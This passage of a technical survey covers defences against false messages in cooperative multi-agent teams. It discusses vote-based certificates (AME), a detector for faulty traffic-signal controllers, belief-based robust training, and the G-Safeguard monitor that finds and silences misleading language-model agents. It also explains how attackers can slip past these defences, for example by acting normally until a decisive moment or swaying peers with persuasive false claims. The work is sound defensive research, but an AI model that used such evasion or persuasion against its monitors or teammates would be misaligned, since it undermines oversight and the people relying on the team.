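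Herm's way of combining messages may even favour a liar. An agent gives more weight to reports about the surroundings when they differ from its own observation, because they are more likely to add something new. That makes sense in an honest team, but it also means a liar can gain influence by inventing a report unlike anything the receiver has seen.

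## Voting over subsets of messages

A filter trained on examples of attacks can fail against an attack missing from those examples. Sun et al. tried to remove this weakness with the *Ablated Message Ensemble* (AME), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. An agent using AME works out its action many times, each time from a different small subset of its messages, and then takes the action that most subsets lead to. It never decides which messages are false. If false messages reach few enough of the subsets, a proof called a *certificate* guarantees a limit on what they can make the agent do, whatever they contain.

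### Training on a few messages at a time

An agent in a team of *N* receives *N* − 1 messages at every step. A preprint of the same work, *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* by Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), describes how the agent learns to act on only *k* of them. At each training step, it draws *k* messages at random and chooses an action based on these and its own history. All the messages in training are honest. The training can use any reinforcement learning algorithm.

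After training, the agent runs this network on every subset of *k* messages, and each run outputs a proposed action. If the agent chooses from a list, such as left or right, it takes the action with the most votes. If its action consists of continuous numbers, such as an acceleration in two directions, it takes the median proposal for each number.

The attacker may change up to *C* of the *N* − 1 messages at every step, and the agent doesn't know which ones. The changes can be of any size, unlike the small alterations that Tu and colleagues trained against. *C* must be less than half of *N* − 1. (The limit for the Byzantine generals was a third, but they had to agree with one another, whereas here each agent decides for itself.)

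*C* is the number of false messages, which can exceed the number of liars. If honest robots forward sums of what they have heard, as in the graph filter, one liar's number can spoil the messages of several neighbours, and each spoiled message counts towards *C*. An intruder that can pose as several teammates can also send several false messages, so the team still needs authentication.

### Counting the clean subsets

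Call a subset clean if it contains no false message. The total number of subsets and the number of clean ones are

$$T = \binom{N-1}{k}, \qquad T_{\text{clean}} = \binom{N-1-C}{k},$$

because a clean subset takes all its *k* messages from the *N* − 1 − *C* honest ones. False messages can affect the other $T - T_{\text{clean}}$ subsets, and in the worst case the attacker decides how all of those vote.

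When the agent chooses from a list of actions, the winning action needs more than $T - T_{\text{clean}}$ votes. Subsets containing an attacker's message can't supply that many, so at least one clean subset must have voted for the winner.

For continuous actions, the condition is $T_{\text{clean}} > T/2$. If more than half of a set of numbers are clean, the median lies within the range of the clean ones, however extreme the others are.

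With nine agents, a receiver has eight messages, which form 28 subsets of two. If two messages are false, the six honest ones form 15 clean pairs, so the median condition holds. The other 13 pairs contain at least one false message, so a winning action needs at least 14 votes. With subsets of three, only 20 of the 56 are clean, and the median condition fails. The table gives the number of clean subsets for a receiver with eight messages.

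| Messages per subset | All subsets | Clean, 1 false message | Clean, 2 false messages | Clean, 3 false messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 56 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 70 | 35 | 15 | 5 |

The median condition holds in six of these twelve cases. With one false message, subsets can contain up to three messages; with two, up to two; and with three, only one. For *k* = 1 the condition reduces to *C* < (*N* − 1)/2, which is the limit in the threat model. A team can therefore withstand false messages up to that limit only if each vote uses a single message. It needs at least four agents to withstand even one false message.

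### What the certificate guarantees

When the first condition holds, the agent takes an action that the trained policy could have taken on some subset of honest messages. The agent can check this at every step by counting votes, and needs to know only *N*, *k* and the number of false messages it wants to withstand. But an attacker can make the condition fail if the subsets of honest messages disagree. If 10 of the 15 pairs of honest messages vote for left and 5 for up, and the other 13 pairs vote for right, then right wins but is one vote short of the certificate.

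Even when the condition holds, the winning action may have little support among honest pairs. If 13 honest pairs vote for left and 2 for right, the attacker can add its 13 votes to right, which then wins by 15 to 13 with a valid certificate. The proof rules out actions that no honest subset would propose, but the attacker may still be able to choose among those that some honest subset does propose.

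For continuous actions, each number in the action is guaranteed to lie within the range that clean subsets proposed. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car for which honest messages suggest 40 or 50 miles an hour, so 45 is also safe. They acknowledge that the range can contain unsafe actions. For example, a car may have to pass a tree on the left (−1) or on the right (+1). If 7 clean pairs propose −1, 8 propose +1 and the other 13 pairs propose 0, the median is 0 and the car drives into the tree.

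The certificates for the return follow from those for single actions, and they are much weaker than they may sound. When an agent chooses from a list of actions and the vote passes its test at every step, the return under attack is at least the lowest return the trained policy could get without an attack if it used a random honest subset at each step. That lowest return is taken over every possible run, including runs in which the draw is unlucky at every step.

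Sun and colleagues suggest estimating the minimum by running the policy during training, but ordinary runs may never come near it. Suppose a robot falls into a pit only if it moves towards it ten steps in a row, and that at each step 2 of the 28 honest pairs would lead it that way. Without an attack, a robot that draws one pair at random at each step falls in about once in 290 billion runs. With the votes divided 13 to 2 as above, an attacker can make it fall in every time.

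For continuous actions, the bound on the value of a state, meaning the expected discounted return from there on, is

$$\min_{\text{attacks}} V_{\text{attacked}} \;\ge\; V_{\text{honest}} - \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in immediate reward between any two actions in the honest range, $\epsilon_P$ is the largest total difference in the probabilities of the next state, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value of a state. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ = 0.99, $V_{\max}$ is 100. If both differences are only 0.01, the loss term is (0.01 + 0.99)/0.01 = 100, so the bound does not rule out the attacker eliminating all the reward. In a world without randomness, two accelerations that lead to even slightly different positions give $\epsilon_P$ its maximum of 2. The bound therefore guarantees little for most moving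 robots, even when the certificate for each action is useful.

The counting is also valid only if a false message affects the decision through the current subset alone. A policy with memory might store information from a false message at one step and carry it into every subset at the next, including those that contain no false messages.

Each certificate covers only one agent. An attacker that sends different messages to different agents can therefore stop them from acting together even when each agent's action is certified. This may be one reason why AME did so badly in the hallway tasks of Mao and colleagues, although their rewritten version may not have represented the original method fairly.

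### When the best-informed robot loses the vote

AME relies on honest messages that overlap and suggest similar decisions. If only one robot has important information, the vote can suppress it even when every message is honest.

Nine robots are in a damaged building, and one of them must choose between a short corridor on the left and a longer one on the right. It receives eight honest messages, including one from a robot that has seen that the left corridor has collapsed. The policy turns right whenever its input includes this warning and left otherwise. Of the 28 possible pairs of messages, 7 include the warning, so left wins by 21 votes to 7. Because 21 is well above the 14 votes needed to withstand two liars, the certificate is valid, but the robot enters the collapsed corridor.

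Two informed robots appear in 13 of the 28 pairs, so left still wins by 15 to 13. With three informed robots, right wins by 18 to 10. If two of the eight senders lie to make the robot go left, and every pair with a false message votes left, then right wins only if at least five of the six honest senders give the warning. If four do, the vote is tied.

This weakness is hard to separate from the protection. Any given message appears in a share *k*/(*N* − 1) of the subsets. The median condition for a single liar requires this share to be below one half, so that the liar can't reach a majority of subsets. An honest robot with unique information can't reach a majority either. (With a list of actions, it can still win if the other subsets split their votes among several alternatives.)

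Small teams may have made this worse in the tests of Yu and colleagues, where AME was slow even without attackers. In a team of five, each agent receives four messages, so the median condition permits only *k* = 1. If Yu and colleagues followed that condition, each vote used a single message.

### Tests against random and trained attackers

Sun and colleagues tested AME in two tasks where agents help one another only by sharing information. In FoodCollector, nine agents each look for food of their own colour in a two-dimensional world with an obstacle and poison. An agent loses 0.5 points for every step until it eats its food and 1 point for touching poison. When an agent sees another agent's food, it sends that agent its own position and its distance from the food. Sun and colleagues ran one version in which agents choose from a list of movements and another in which they set their acceleration.

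In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers. At every step, each buyer goes to a random distributor, and distributors lose points when their stock doesn't match demand. The distributors tell one another what their buyers asked for. These reports suit a vote well because all ten distributors observe samples of the same overall demand.

The experimenters designed the message content by hand in both tasks. They set *k* to 2, the largest value that satisfies the median condition against two attackers. They attacked a single victim and measured its own reward. In FoodCollector, the *non-adaptive* attackers sent messages in which every number was randomly 1 or −1. In InventoryManager, these attackers shuffled the demand figures, swapped the highest and lowest, or reflected the figures around their average.

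The *adaptive* attackers learned by reinforcement learning, with the victim's loss as their reward, and could send anything within the valid range. Sun and colleagues consider them close to the worst case because, in theory, the most harmful attack is the solution to such a learning problem. Training may not find that attack in practice, but the certificate for each action doesn't depend on whether it does.

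They compared AME with a policy that had no defence and with *adversarial training*, which alternated between training the victim and training two attackers. They graph the rewards, averaged over five training runs, so the comparisons mostly show only which curve is higher. Both alternatives lost much of their reward under attack, and under strong adaptive attacks they sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages. AME earned about as much with one or two attackers as with none.

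The certificate does not cover three attackers, because only 10 of the 28 pairs are then clean. AME still did better than the other two policies. The attackers could have taken full advantage only by making nearly all of the other 18 pairs agree on one harmful action, which is difficult because most of those pairs also contain an honest message.

Adversarial training did no better than no defence, although similar training had worked well for the self-driving cars of Tu and colleagues. Sun and colleagues suspect that the number of agents, the uncertainty about which messages were false and the size of the changes made it too hard to adapt. *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* raises a related concern, that simple adversarial training can make a team generalise worse, and trains the team against a population of attackers instead.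 The failure in FoodCollector and InventoryManager is therefore evidence only against alternating training with one set of attackers.

A third task used learned messages. Nine agents moved around a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection, each seeing a 5-by-5 patch, and had to name the digit after five steps. Trained attackers again misled the undefended team and the team with adversarial training, while AME stayed accurate. When attackers sent random messages, the undefended team coped with a few but did much worse when six of the eight incoming messages were random, while AME still performed well.

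That last result goes far beyond the certificate, which covers two false messages at *k* = 2. Random messages are presumably less dangerous because they push in different directions and leave the few clean subsets with more influence. Messages also feed into the agents' memory, so the proof may not cover this task even with two attackers.

### Choosing the size of the subsets

A larger *k* lets each vote use more information but also makes each subset more likely to include a false message. In FoodCollector and InventoryManager, the reward without attackers increased with *k*. Under two attackers, *k* = 2 gave a good balance, and larger subsets still did better than no defence even though they did not meet the median condition. When *k* equals *N* − 1, there is only one subset and AME becomes an ordinary policy.

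Sun and colleagues recommend the largest *k* that satisfies the median condition for the number of false messages the designer expects. In the damaged building, *k* also determines how many of the eight honest senders must have seen the collapse for right to win. At least five must have seen it when the policy reads single messages, and at least three when it reads pairs.

They also propose removing some false messages before the vote, which would allow larger subsets. The agent computes the action it would take on each message alone and measures that action's distance from the median of these actions. In a test with two attackers and six honest senders, the attackers' distances were clearly larger on average over 20 episodes. In a team of 30 with three false messages, the largest permitted *k* is 5, but it rises to 8 if the agent correctly discards a false one.

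This detector has no guarantee, and it can worsen the vote's main weakness by permanently excluding an honest robot. The only robot that knows about the collapsed corridor would also recommend an action far from the median. If the agent discards that robot's warning, two liars remain among seven messages instead of eight, which weakens the certificate.

### The cost of counting every subset

AME trains only one policy, so the defence adds no networks. After training, the agent must run the policy once for every subset of messages at every step. With subsets of two messages, this means 28 runs for nine agents and 36 for ten. These runs take little compute in FoodCollector, where the networks have only two hidden layers of 64 units.

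The number of subsets grows quickly with the size of the team and of the subsets. For 30 agents and *k* = 5, there are 118,755 subsets. After the agent has discarded one message and raised *k* to 8, there are about 3.1 million. Larger subsets preserve more of the team's information, so the subset size that gives the best normal performance can also require the most computation.

The agent can instead draw a random sample of *D* subsets and vote over those. The guarantee then holds only with a certain probability. For continuous actions, it is the probability that more than half of the sampled subsets are clean:

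$$p_D = \frac{1}{\binom{T}{D}}\sum_{j=\lfloor D/2\rfloor+1}^{D}\binom{T_{\text{clean}}}{j}\binom{T-T_{\text{clean}}}{D-j}.$$

With 15 clean subsets out of 28, this probability is 54% for one sampled subset, 57% for 5, 66% for 15 and 86% for 25. Clean subsets have such a narrow majority that the agent must examine nearly all 28 subsets to be sure of it. The probability also covers only one step. If the agent draws a new sample at each step, 86% per step guarantees only a 22% chance that ten steps in a row all stay within the honest range. Sun and colleagues had criticised an earlier method from image recognition for the same loss of certainty over time.

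Sampling works much better when false messages are a small minority. If 2 of 29 messages are false and *k* is 3, about 80% of the 3,654 subsets are clean, and most subsets in a sample of 25 are clean more than 99.9% of the time.

In practice the losses were smaller than the formula allows. With two attackers in FoodCollector, performance fell as the agent sampled fewer pairs of messages, but an agent that used only one random pair per step still earned much more than one without a defence. With a single pair there is no vote, so the benefit comes from reading two messages instead of eight, which excludes both false messages about half the time, and from a policy that has learned to act on only two.

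### Certificates for small changes to every message

AME counts a message with a tiny error the same as one an attacker invented. If radio noise slightly alters all eight messages, no subset is clean, and the certificate guarantees nothing about the result.

*Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) criticises earlier defences for assuming that an attacker can alter only a limited number of channels. Its system, CroMAC, treats each message as one view of the same situation and aims to guarantee a lower bound on the value of the agent's actions when messages change. The guarantee requires a limit on the size of the changes, but not on their number.

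Such a bound can guide a decision. In an invented example, an agent estimates that going left is worth 5 and going right 4. Changes to the messages within the allowed size could lower the first estimate by 2 and the second by 0.5. The guaranteed values are then 3 and 3.5, so a cautious agent goes right. This method compares how good the actions are in the worst case, whereas AME guarantees only that honest messages could have led to the action. But the bound is only as reliable as the agent's value estimates. It also doesn't cover a liar that replaces its whole message, unless the allowed size is so large that the bounds become useless.

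CroMAC failed completely under one of the attacks that Song and colleagues tried. This doesn't refute its certificate, which applies only to changes within the assumed limit, but it shows that performance can collapse beyond such a limit.

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) uses another technique, *policy smoothing*, which adds random noise to a policy's inputs so that small changes affect its decisions less. The researchers certified teams of two and four agents, trained with two common algorithms in two environments, and found their bounds much tighter than those of earlier methods for reinforcement learning. A vote over messages can't protect a team of two, because each agent receives only one message and that message may be false.

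Standen and colleagues designed a selective attacker that picks the most vulnerable agent, messages and moments. AME's guarantee for single actions holds whichever messages such an attacker alters and whenever it acts, as long as it alters no more than *C* messages at a step and the votes pass their test. A certificate for small changes holds however many messages the attacker alters, but only if each change is small enough. Neither covers an attacker that makes large changes to most of the messages at once.

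## Finding the faulty controllers in a traffic-signal network

An agent that votes over subsets of its messages can act safely without knowing which senders are bad. The people who run the team still need to know which members to repair or replace. In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) tried to find the faulty controllers in simulated road networks with up to 100 traffic lights.

The traffic lights stand at the junctions of a square grid, and each junction has its own controller. A controller observes the local traffic and chooses a phase, which determines the directions that get a green light. It also receives information from neighbouring controllers through an existing system called BayesG. At every step, a network in BayesG computes the probability that the controller will use each neighbour's information. These probabilities make up a *mask*, which changes with the traffic. The method is Bayesian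 because each link between controllers has a prior probability of 0.2, which favours few links, and training moves the mask away from this value where that helps.

BARD-MARL leaves this trained policy unchanged and uses the records of a finished run to rank the controllers from most to least suspicious. It judges each controller by everything that controller did during the run, whereas Xue and colleagues' detector judged single messages.

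### Four ways for a controller to go wrong

The bad controllers appear only in testing, and there are four kinds of attack:

- Observation flip: the attack inverts the information about queues, so a long queue looks short.
- Random noise: the attack adds random errors to the observations.
- Fixed action: the controller always chooses the same phase.
- Coordinated: several controllers all aim for the same phase.

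Each of these controllers passes on what it observes without making anything up. In the flip and noise attacks, the observations are false, which spoils both the controller's actions and the information it shares. In the other two attacks, the observations stay correct and the harm comes from how the controller runs its traffic light. A message filter could not detect this kind of fault, because a controller can report its queues accurately while never letting them move.

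### Evidence from behaviour and from the mask

To describe the controllers' behaviour, Murimi sorts all their observations into eight groups of similar traffic situations. Each combination of a group and a chosen phase becomes a node in a controller's *policy graph*, and an arrow connects each node to the one that follows it in the record. The graph for a light with four phases can have up to 32 nodes, but a controller stuck on one phase can reach only eight of them.

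The detector summarises each graph in numbers such as its size, its density and how predictable the transitions are. It adds simple statistics, including the average reward and how often the controller chose its most frequent phase, for a total of about twenty numbers per controller.

The other evidence measures how far a controller's mask departs from the prior. For controller *i* over *T* steps, it is

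$$k_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}\left[q_{ij}^t\log\frac{q_{ij}^t}{0.2} + (1-q_{ij}^t)\log\frac{1-q_{ij}^t}{0.8}\right],$$

where $q_{ij}^t$ is the mask probability for neighbour *j* at step *t*. A link with probability 0.2 adds nothing, one with 0.05 adds 0.09 and one with 0.9 adds 1.15. Murimi treats a high total as a reason for distrust.

This total measures how a controller treats the messages it receives, not whether its neighbours treat its own messages as reliable. Flipped observations can change the total, because the mask depends on what the controller observes, but a controller stuck on one phase may have an ordinary mask. The total also has more terms for a junction with four neighbours than for a corner junction with two, so a controller's position can affect it.

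The detector finds unusual behaviour with *Isolation Forest*, a standard method that needs no labelled examples of bad controllers. The method repeatedly picks one of the numbers at random and splits the controllers at a random value, until each controller is alone. Unusual controllers tend to be alone after only a few splits.

Murimi combined the two kinds of evidence in two ways. Version 1 rescales $k_i$ and the behaviour score to between 0 and 1, then averages them. Version 2 puts all the behaviour numbers, $k_i$, and the mean and standard deviation of the mask probabilities into a single Isolation Forest.

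### When combining the evidence helped

The experiments used grids of 25 and 100 controllers, with 10%, 20% or 30% of them bad. The main measure was AUC-ROC, the chance that a random bad controller ranks as more suspicious than a random honest one. Murimi averaged results over five runs of the detector where these were available. The best-known figures all come from tests with 10% bad controllers:

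- On 25 controllers, version 1 scored 0.843 under observation flips.
- On 25 controllers, behaviour alone scored 0.917 under the coordinated attack.
- On 100 controllers, version 2 scored 0.982 under both the fixed-action and the coordinated attack.

The averages over all three shares of bad controllers are much lower. The table also includes two simpler detectors, one that looks for statistically unusual observations and one that checks messages for consistency.

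| Controllers | Evidence | Observation flip | Random noise | Fixed action | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Behaviour only | 0.589 | 0.541 | 0.584 | 0.602 |
| 25 | Mask only | 0.719 | 0.538 | 0.289 | 0.324 |
| 25 | Version 1 | 0.752 | 0.530 | 0.364 | 0.392 |
| 25 | Version 2 | 0.636 | 0.488 | 0.592 | 0.607 |
| 25 | Unusual observations | 0.620 | 0.511 | 0.337 | 0.380 |
| 25 | Message consistency | 0.736 | – | 0.551 | 0.608 |
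| 100 | Behaviour only | 0.503 | 0.524 | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| 100 | Mask only | 0.331 | 0.348 | 0.340 | 0.341 |
| 100 | Version 1 | 0.388 | 0.411 | 0.742 | 0.721 |
| 100 | Version 2 | 0.571 | 0.541 | 0.905 | 0.889 |
| 100 | Unusual observations | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.705 | 0.713 |

Against observation flips on the small grid, version 1, which combined the evidence, did better than either kind of evidence alone, though the simple consistency check came close. On the large grid, version 2 beat behaviour alone by only about one point under the fixed-action and coordinated attacks, so nearly all of its performance there came from the behavioural evidence. Against flips and noise on that grid, the simple check for unusual observations did better than both versions.

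Averaging in bad evidence can also make the ranking worse. Suppose a stuck controller scores 0.9 for behaviour and 0.1 for its mask, while an honest one scores 0.3 and 0.8. Behaviour alone ranks them correctly, but the averages are 0.5 and 0.55, so the honest controller looks more suspect. Something similar may have happened on the large grid, where, against fixed actions, version 1 scored 0.742 and behaviour alone scored 0.895.

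On the large grid, the mask evidence was worse than guessing at finding the faulty controllers, by almost the same amount for every attack. This could be because the score mostly reflected position and the faulty controllers happened to be at junctions with fewer neighbours, but Murimi did not test this. Ranking controllers by reward gave exactly 0.500 every time, which is the result when all controllers have the same score, as they would if each received the same network-wide reward.

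The 0.917 on the small grid depends on very few cases, because 10% of 25 controllers is only two or three. Since the average over the three shares is 0.602, the average for 20% and 30% must be about 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Isolation Forest flags rare behaviour, and when a third of the controllers favour the same phase, their behaviour is no longer rare. Version 2 did much better on the large grid, averaging about 0.84 for the two larger shares under the same attack.

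All four attacks follow simple rules. None of the bad controllers learned to avoid the detector, for instance by occasionally switching phases to make its policy graph look normal.

### How many honest controllers get flagged

AUC-ROC measures how well a detector ranks controllers, but an operator still has to decide how far down the ranking to flag them. Suppose 10 of 100 controllers are bad and the detector catches all of them. The number of the other 90 that it also flags depends on its false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest controllers it wrongly flags.

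| False-alarm rate | Honest controllers flagged, out of 90 | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 8% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 31% |
| 10% | 9 | 47% |
| 20% | 18 | 64% |

At a 10% false-alarm rate, nearly half the flagged controllers are honest. If only one controller in 100 were bad, even a 5% rate would flag about five honest ones for each bad one.

In the experiments, the detector received the true share of bad controllers and flagged exactly that share. With 100 controllers and 10% bad, version 2 had an F1 score of 0.78 under the coordinated attack. Because the number of flags equaled the number of bad controllers, F1 is the share of flags that were correct. On average, then, about eight of the ten flagged controllers were bad and two were honest, a false-alarm rate of about 2.4%. On the small grid, version 1's F1 score under a 10% observation flip was only 0.5.

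A real operator wouldn't know how many controllers were bad. An operator who assumed 20 when there were 10 would flag at least 10 honest controllers, however good the ranking. Murimi leaves the choice of a threshold to future work.

### Why finding the fault does not restore the traffic

Murimi also tried cutting the flagged controllers' links without retraining the policy. These controllers could no longer send information to their neighbours or receive any from them, but they still used their own observations.

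This response did not meet the preset success criteria across all conditions. It helped in some cases but did statistically significant harm in one test with random noise. Murimi therefore claims only detection as a result and treats the response as preliminary.

Cutting links solves only part of the problem. A light stuck on one phase still blocks the road after its controller stops communicating, and the queue can spread to other junctions. To fix that, somebody would have to take over the light, for example by putting it on a fixed timetable. A false alarm also does harm, because an honest controller and its neighbours lose each other's information. The detector also needs the record of a run before it can flag a controller, so some of the damage has already happened by then.

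### Acting on a belief about who is bad

An agent can act on a suspicion before it is sure. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained agents that change how they cooperate as their suspicion grows. Every agent gets a hidden type at the start of each episode, either cooperative or adversarial, which stays fixed until the end. In the main model, at most one agent is adversarial, and the adversary replaces that agent's actions with whatever harms the team most. The agents have no message channel, so they must judge one another from what they observe.

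Earlier robust methods looked for one policy that does well on average over the possible types, weighted by their probabilities before the episode. Li and colleagues use the probabilities given the agent's history *H* instead. In simplified form, the team chooses its policy $\pi$ to achieve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid H)}\left[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\right],$$

where $\theta$ lists the agents' types, $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's policy and $V_\theta(s)$ is the return the team can expect from state *s* with those types. The earlier methods use $p(\theta)$ in place of $p(\theta\mid H)$.

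Suppose a robot can lift a crate with a partner or do a smaller job alone. Lifting gives a reward of 10 with an honest partner and −20 with an adversary, while the smaller job always gives 3. If the partner is honest with probability 0.9, the expected reward for lifting is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the robot should lift.

Now the partner steps back from the crate. An honest partner does this 10% of the time and an adversary 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the partner is an adversary rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09) = 0.47. Lifting is now worth about −4, so the robot should work alone. A detector that flags a partner only when this probability exceeds 0.5 would still not flag this one.

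Li and colleagues proved that this game has an equilibrium when the sets of agents, states, observations and actions are finite, though the best policies may have to include random choices. They also proved that, against a worst-case adversary, their policy eventually does at least as well as one based on the initial probabilities, because the agents' beliefs converge to the true types. This guarantee holds only as time goes to infinity, and only if the adversary's behaviour reveals its type. If an adversary acts normally until a decisive moment, the other agents have no evidence against it before then.

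In practice the agents can't apply Bayes' rule exactly, since that would require knowing the other agents' policies. Li and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate the types from an agent's history, using the true types as labels. The team and the adversary learn together, and the adversary learns faster so that the team always faces a strong opponent. The training converges to the equilibrium under certain conditions, including that a stable equilibrium exists.

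### Results against a worst-case teammate

Li and colleagues tested the method in a small matrix game, a foraging task with four agents and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. After training, they froze the team and trained a new adversary to control each agent in turn. In all three tasks, the team's reward stayed close to the highest possible under attack and about equal to that of a team told the true types. Without an adversary, the method did about as well as a standard one.

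In the StarCraft games, an adversary could mislead its teammates by its actions, without sending a message. In a team trained on the initial probabilities alone, the adversary moved forward, and two half-healthy marines retreated as if a teammate were coming to help them. This left a badly injured marine exposed, and the enemy killed it at once. The team that used beliefs kept concentrating its fire, and its healthy members shielded the injured ones.

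The tests also included random actions, noisy observations and adversaries trained against other methods. On average across all these, the belief-based team earned about 6% more than the alternatives in the matrix game and in foraging, and 25% more in StarCraft. It coped with noisy observations although it had never trained on them. Li and colleagues explain that false observations do harm by changing an agent's actions, which is the kind of problem the other agents trained for. A method designed for noisy observations did not cope with adversarial actions.

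These teams had very few members and one adversary. With more members and more adversaries, the possible combinations of types multiply, as the hypotheses do in the Gaussian-process filter. A team of 100 with up to ten adversaries has about 19 trillion combinations.

### Learning while the attack is going on

The belief-based team trains in a simulator, where the designer can supply adversaries and label them. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team that has to learn while under attack. A central controller plans an action for every agent. A fixed but unknown group of agents sees the whole plan and may replace its own part. The controller sees the reward and the next state, but not the actions that the agents actually took.

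There are again no messages to filter. The goal is a policy with a high *security value*, which is its return against the worst possible replacements. Write $W(\pi_k)$ for the security value of the policy used in episode *k*, $v^\star$ for the best possible security value and $m_k$ for the expected return under the attack that actually took place. Over *K* episodes, the total shortfall in security is

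$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(v^\star-W(\pi_k)\big)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(v^\star-m_k\big)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(m_k-W(\pi_k)\big).$$

The controller can learn to reduce the first sum on the right because that sum depends on returns the controller observes. The second sum, called the *response gap*, measures how much worse the attack could have been. The controller can't observe this gap, which is large when the attacker holds back.

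Sun and Wang prove that no learning method can get around this. Their example can be restated with traffic lights, where light 2 is compromised and the controller knows it. Each light has two settings, 0 and 1. The team earns a reward of 1 whenever light 2 shows 0. When light 2 shows 1, the team earns that reward only if light 1 has the safe setting, which is 0 in one possible world and 1 in the other.

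The attacker always shows 0, so the team earns 1 in every episode and learns nothing about which setting is safe. If the controller sets light 1 to 0 with probability *p*, its security value is *p* in one world and 1 − *p* in the other. The best possible value is 1 in both, so the two shortfalls add up to 1. After *K* episodes, the expected total shortfall is at least *K*/2 in one of the worlds. Perfect detection would not help, because the controller already knows which light is bad.

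The learning method that Sun and Wang propose makes no attempt to identify the bad agents. It keeps a set of candidate models that its past predictions have not ruled out. It then chooses among policies at random, in proportions that limit how much better a surviving candidate could promise to do than the predicted return. The expected security shortfall grows at most in proportion to

$$H^2 S\sqrt{AK},$$

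apart from logarithmic factors, plus the expected response gap. Here *H* is the number of steps in an episode, *S* the number of states and *A* the number of possible joint plans. If the attacker always does its worst, the response gap is zero and the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

The controller's best plan also depends on what the attacker sees. If the attacker sees the plan before acting, the controller has an optimal policy that makes no random choices. If both must choose at the same time, the controller may need to randomize. For example, suppose the team gets a reward of 1 only when an honest light and a compromised one show different settings. An attacker that can predict the honest light's setting will always match it, but if the controller chooses that setting by coin toss, the team gets the reward half the time.

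The guarantee is still far from practical. It assumes a procedure that nearly solves a difficult optimisation problem in every episode, and Sun and Wang do not show that an efficient one exists. With their published constants, even a one-step problem with one state and two lights of two settings each needs about five million episodes before the bound falls below the largest possible loss. The number of joint plans, *A*, is a further obstacle. For 25 lights with four phases each, *A* is about $10^{15}$, so the factor $\sqrt{A}$ alone is about 34 million.

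## Teams of language models with a misleading member

Most of the messages described so far were lists of numbers, and an operator who intercepted one couldn't tell what it claimed. Agents built on large language models write to one another in ordinary language. One may draft a plan, another search the web and a third check the result. A person or a program can read everything they exchange, which makes a false claim easier to find. But the agents receiving a message can be persuaded by its arguments, and an agent that accepts a false claim repeats it in its own words.

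### How an error spreads through text

In a typical experiment, several agents answer the same question over a few rounds. In each round, every agent gets its neighbours' latest answers as part of its input text and writes a new answer with reasons. At the end, the team takes the majority answer. The communication graph may be a tree, a random graph, a star with one agent at the centre, or a chain in which each agent writes to the next.

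In a team of language models, each model combines its neighbours' messages internally. A robot team's graph filter adds up messages with fixed weights, so an engineer can calculate how far a false report of 40 shifts the output. No such formula exists for a written argument, whose effect depends on the wording, on how many neighbours agree and on whether the receiver can check the claim.

Suppose an honest agent adopts a wrong answer from its neighbour with probability 0.6. In a chain that starts with a liar, the next three agents are misled with probabilities 0.6, 0.36 and 0.22. In a star with the liar at the centre, each outer agent is misled with probability 0.6 in the first round. Agents that resist at first may later hear the claim again from honest teammates. *NetSafe* (2025), a study of how the communication graph affects such attacks, found that larger and more connected teams were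 more vulnerable, and that task performance in a star fell by 29.7%.

### One round of G-Safeguard

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, added a monitor that looks for misleading agents after each round and stops them from sending messages. A round has four steps:

1. The agents answer in turn, each with the question and its neighbours' messages in its input.
2. A text encoder turns each agent's answers so far into a vector, called an *embedding*, that represents their meaning. It does the same for the messages sent over each link.
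3. A graph neural network computes the probability that each agent is an attacker.
4. The monitor removes all outgoing links of the agents it suspects, so nobody hears from them in the next round. They can still receive messages.

In the third step, each layer of the network updates agent *i*'s vector from its own previous vector and those of the agents that write to it:

$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{COMB}\Big(\mathbf{h}_i^{(l-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGR}_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}\,\psi\big(\mathbf{h}_j^{(l-1)},\mathbf{e}_{ij}\big)\Big), \qquad p_i = \sigma\big(f_\theta(\mathbf{h}_i^{(L)})\big).$$

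Here $\mathbf{e}_{ij}$ is the embedding of the messages between *i* and *j*, $\psi$ combines it with the neighbour's vector, AGGR merges the results from all neighbours, and COMB merges the output with the agent's own vector. After *L* layers, a learned function $f_\theta$ and the sigmoid $\sigma$ turn the agent's vector into a probability $p_i$. The network learns from recorded conversations in which the experimenters have labelled the attackers.

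In G-Safeguard, the graph network only monitors the language models, which write all the answers, so an operator can add it to an existing team without retraining the agents. In robot teams, the graph network is the policy. It combines the messages and determines the robot's action, so a false message changes the action directly. A mistake by G-Safeguard's monitor doesn't change any agent's reasoning, but it may leave a liar connected or silence an honest agent. In a chain, silencing one honest agent also cuts off the agents after it from those before it.

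The monitor needs access to the whole conversation, which a robot with a short-range radio would not have. It also combines information from neighbouring agents, which can hide an attacker. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that mixing in too much of the neighbours' information can blur what makes a malicious agent stand out. Their detector therefore adds each agent's original embedding back after the graph network.

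### Five models and three kinds of attack

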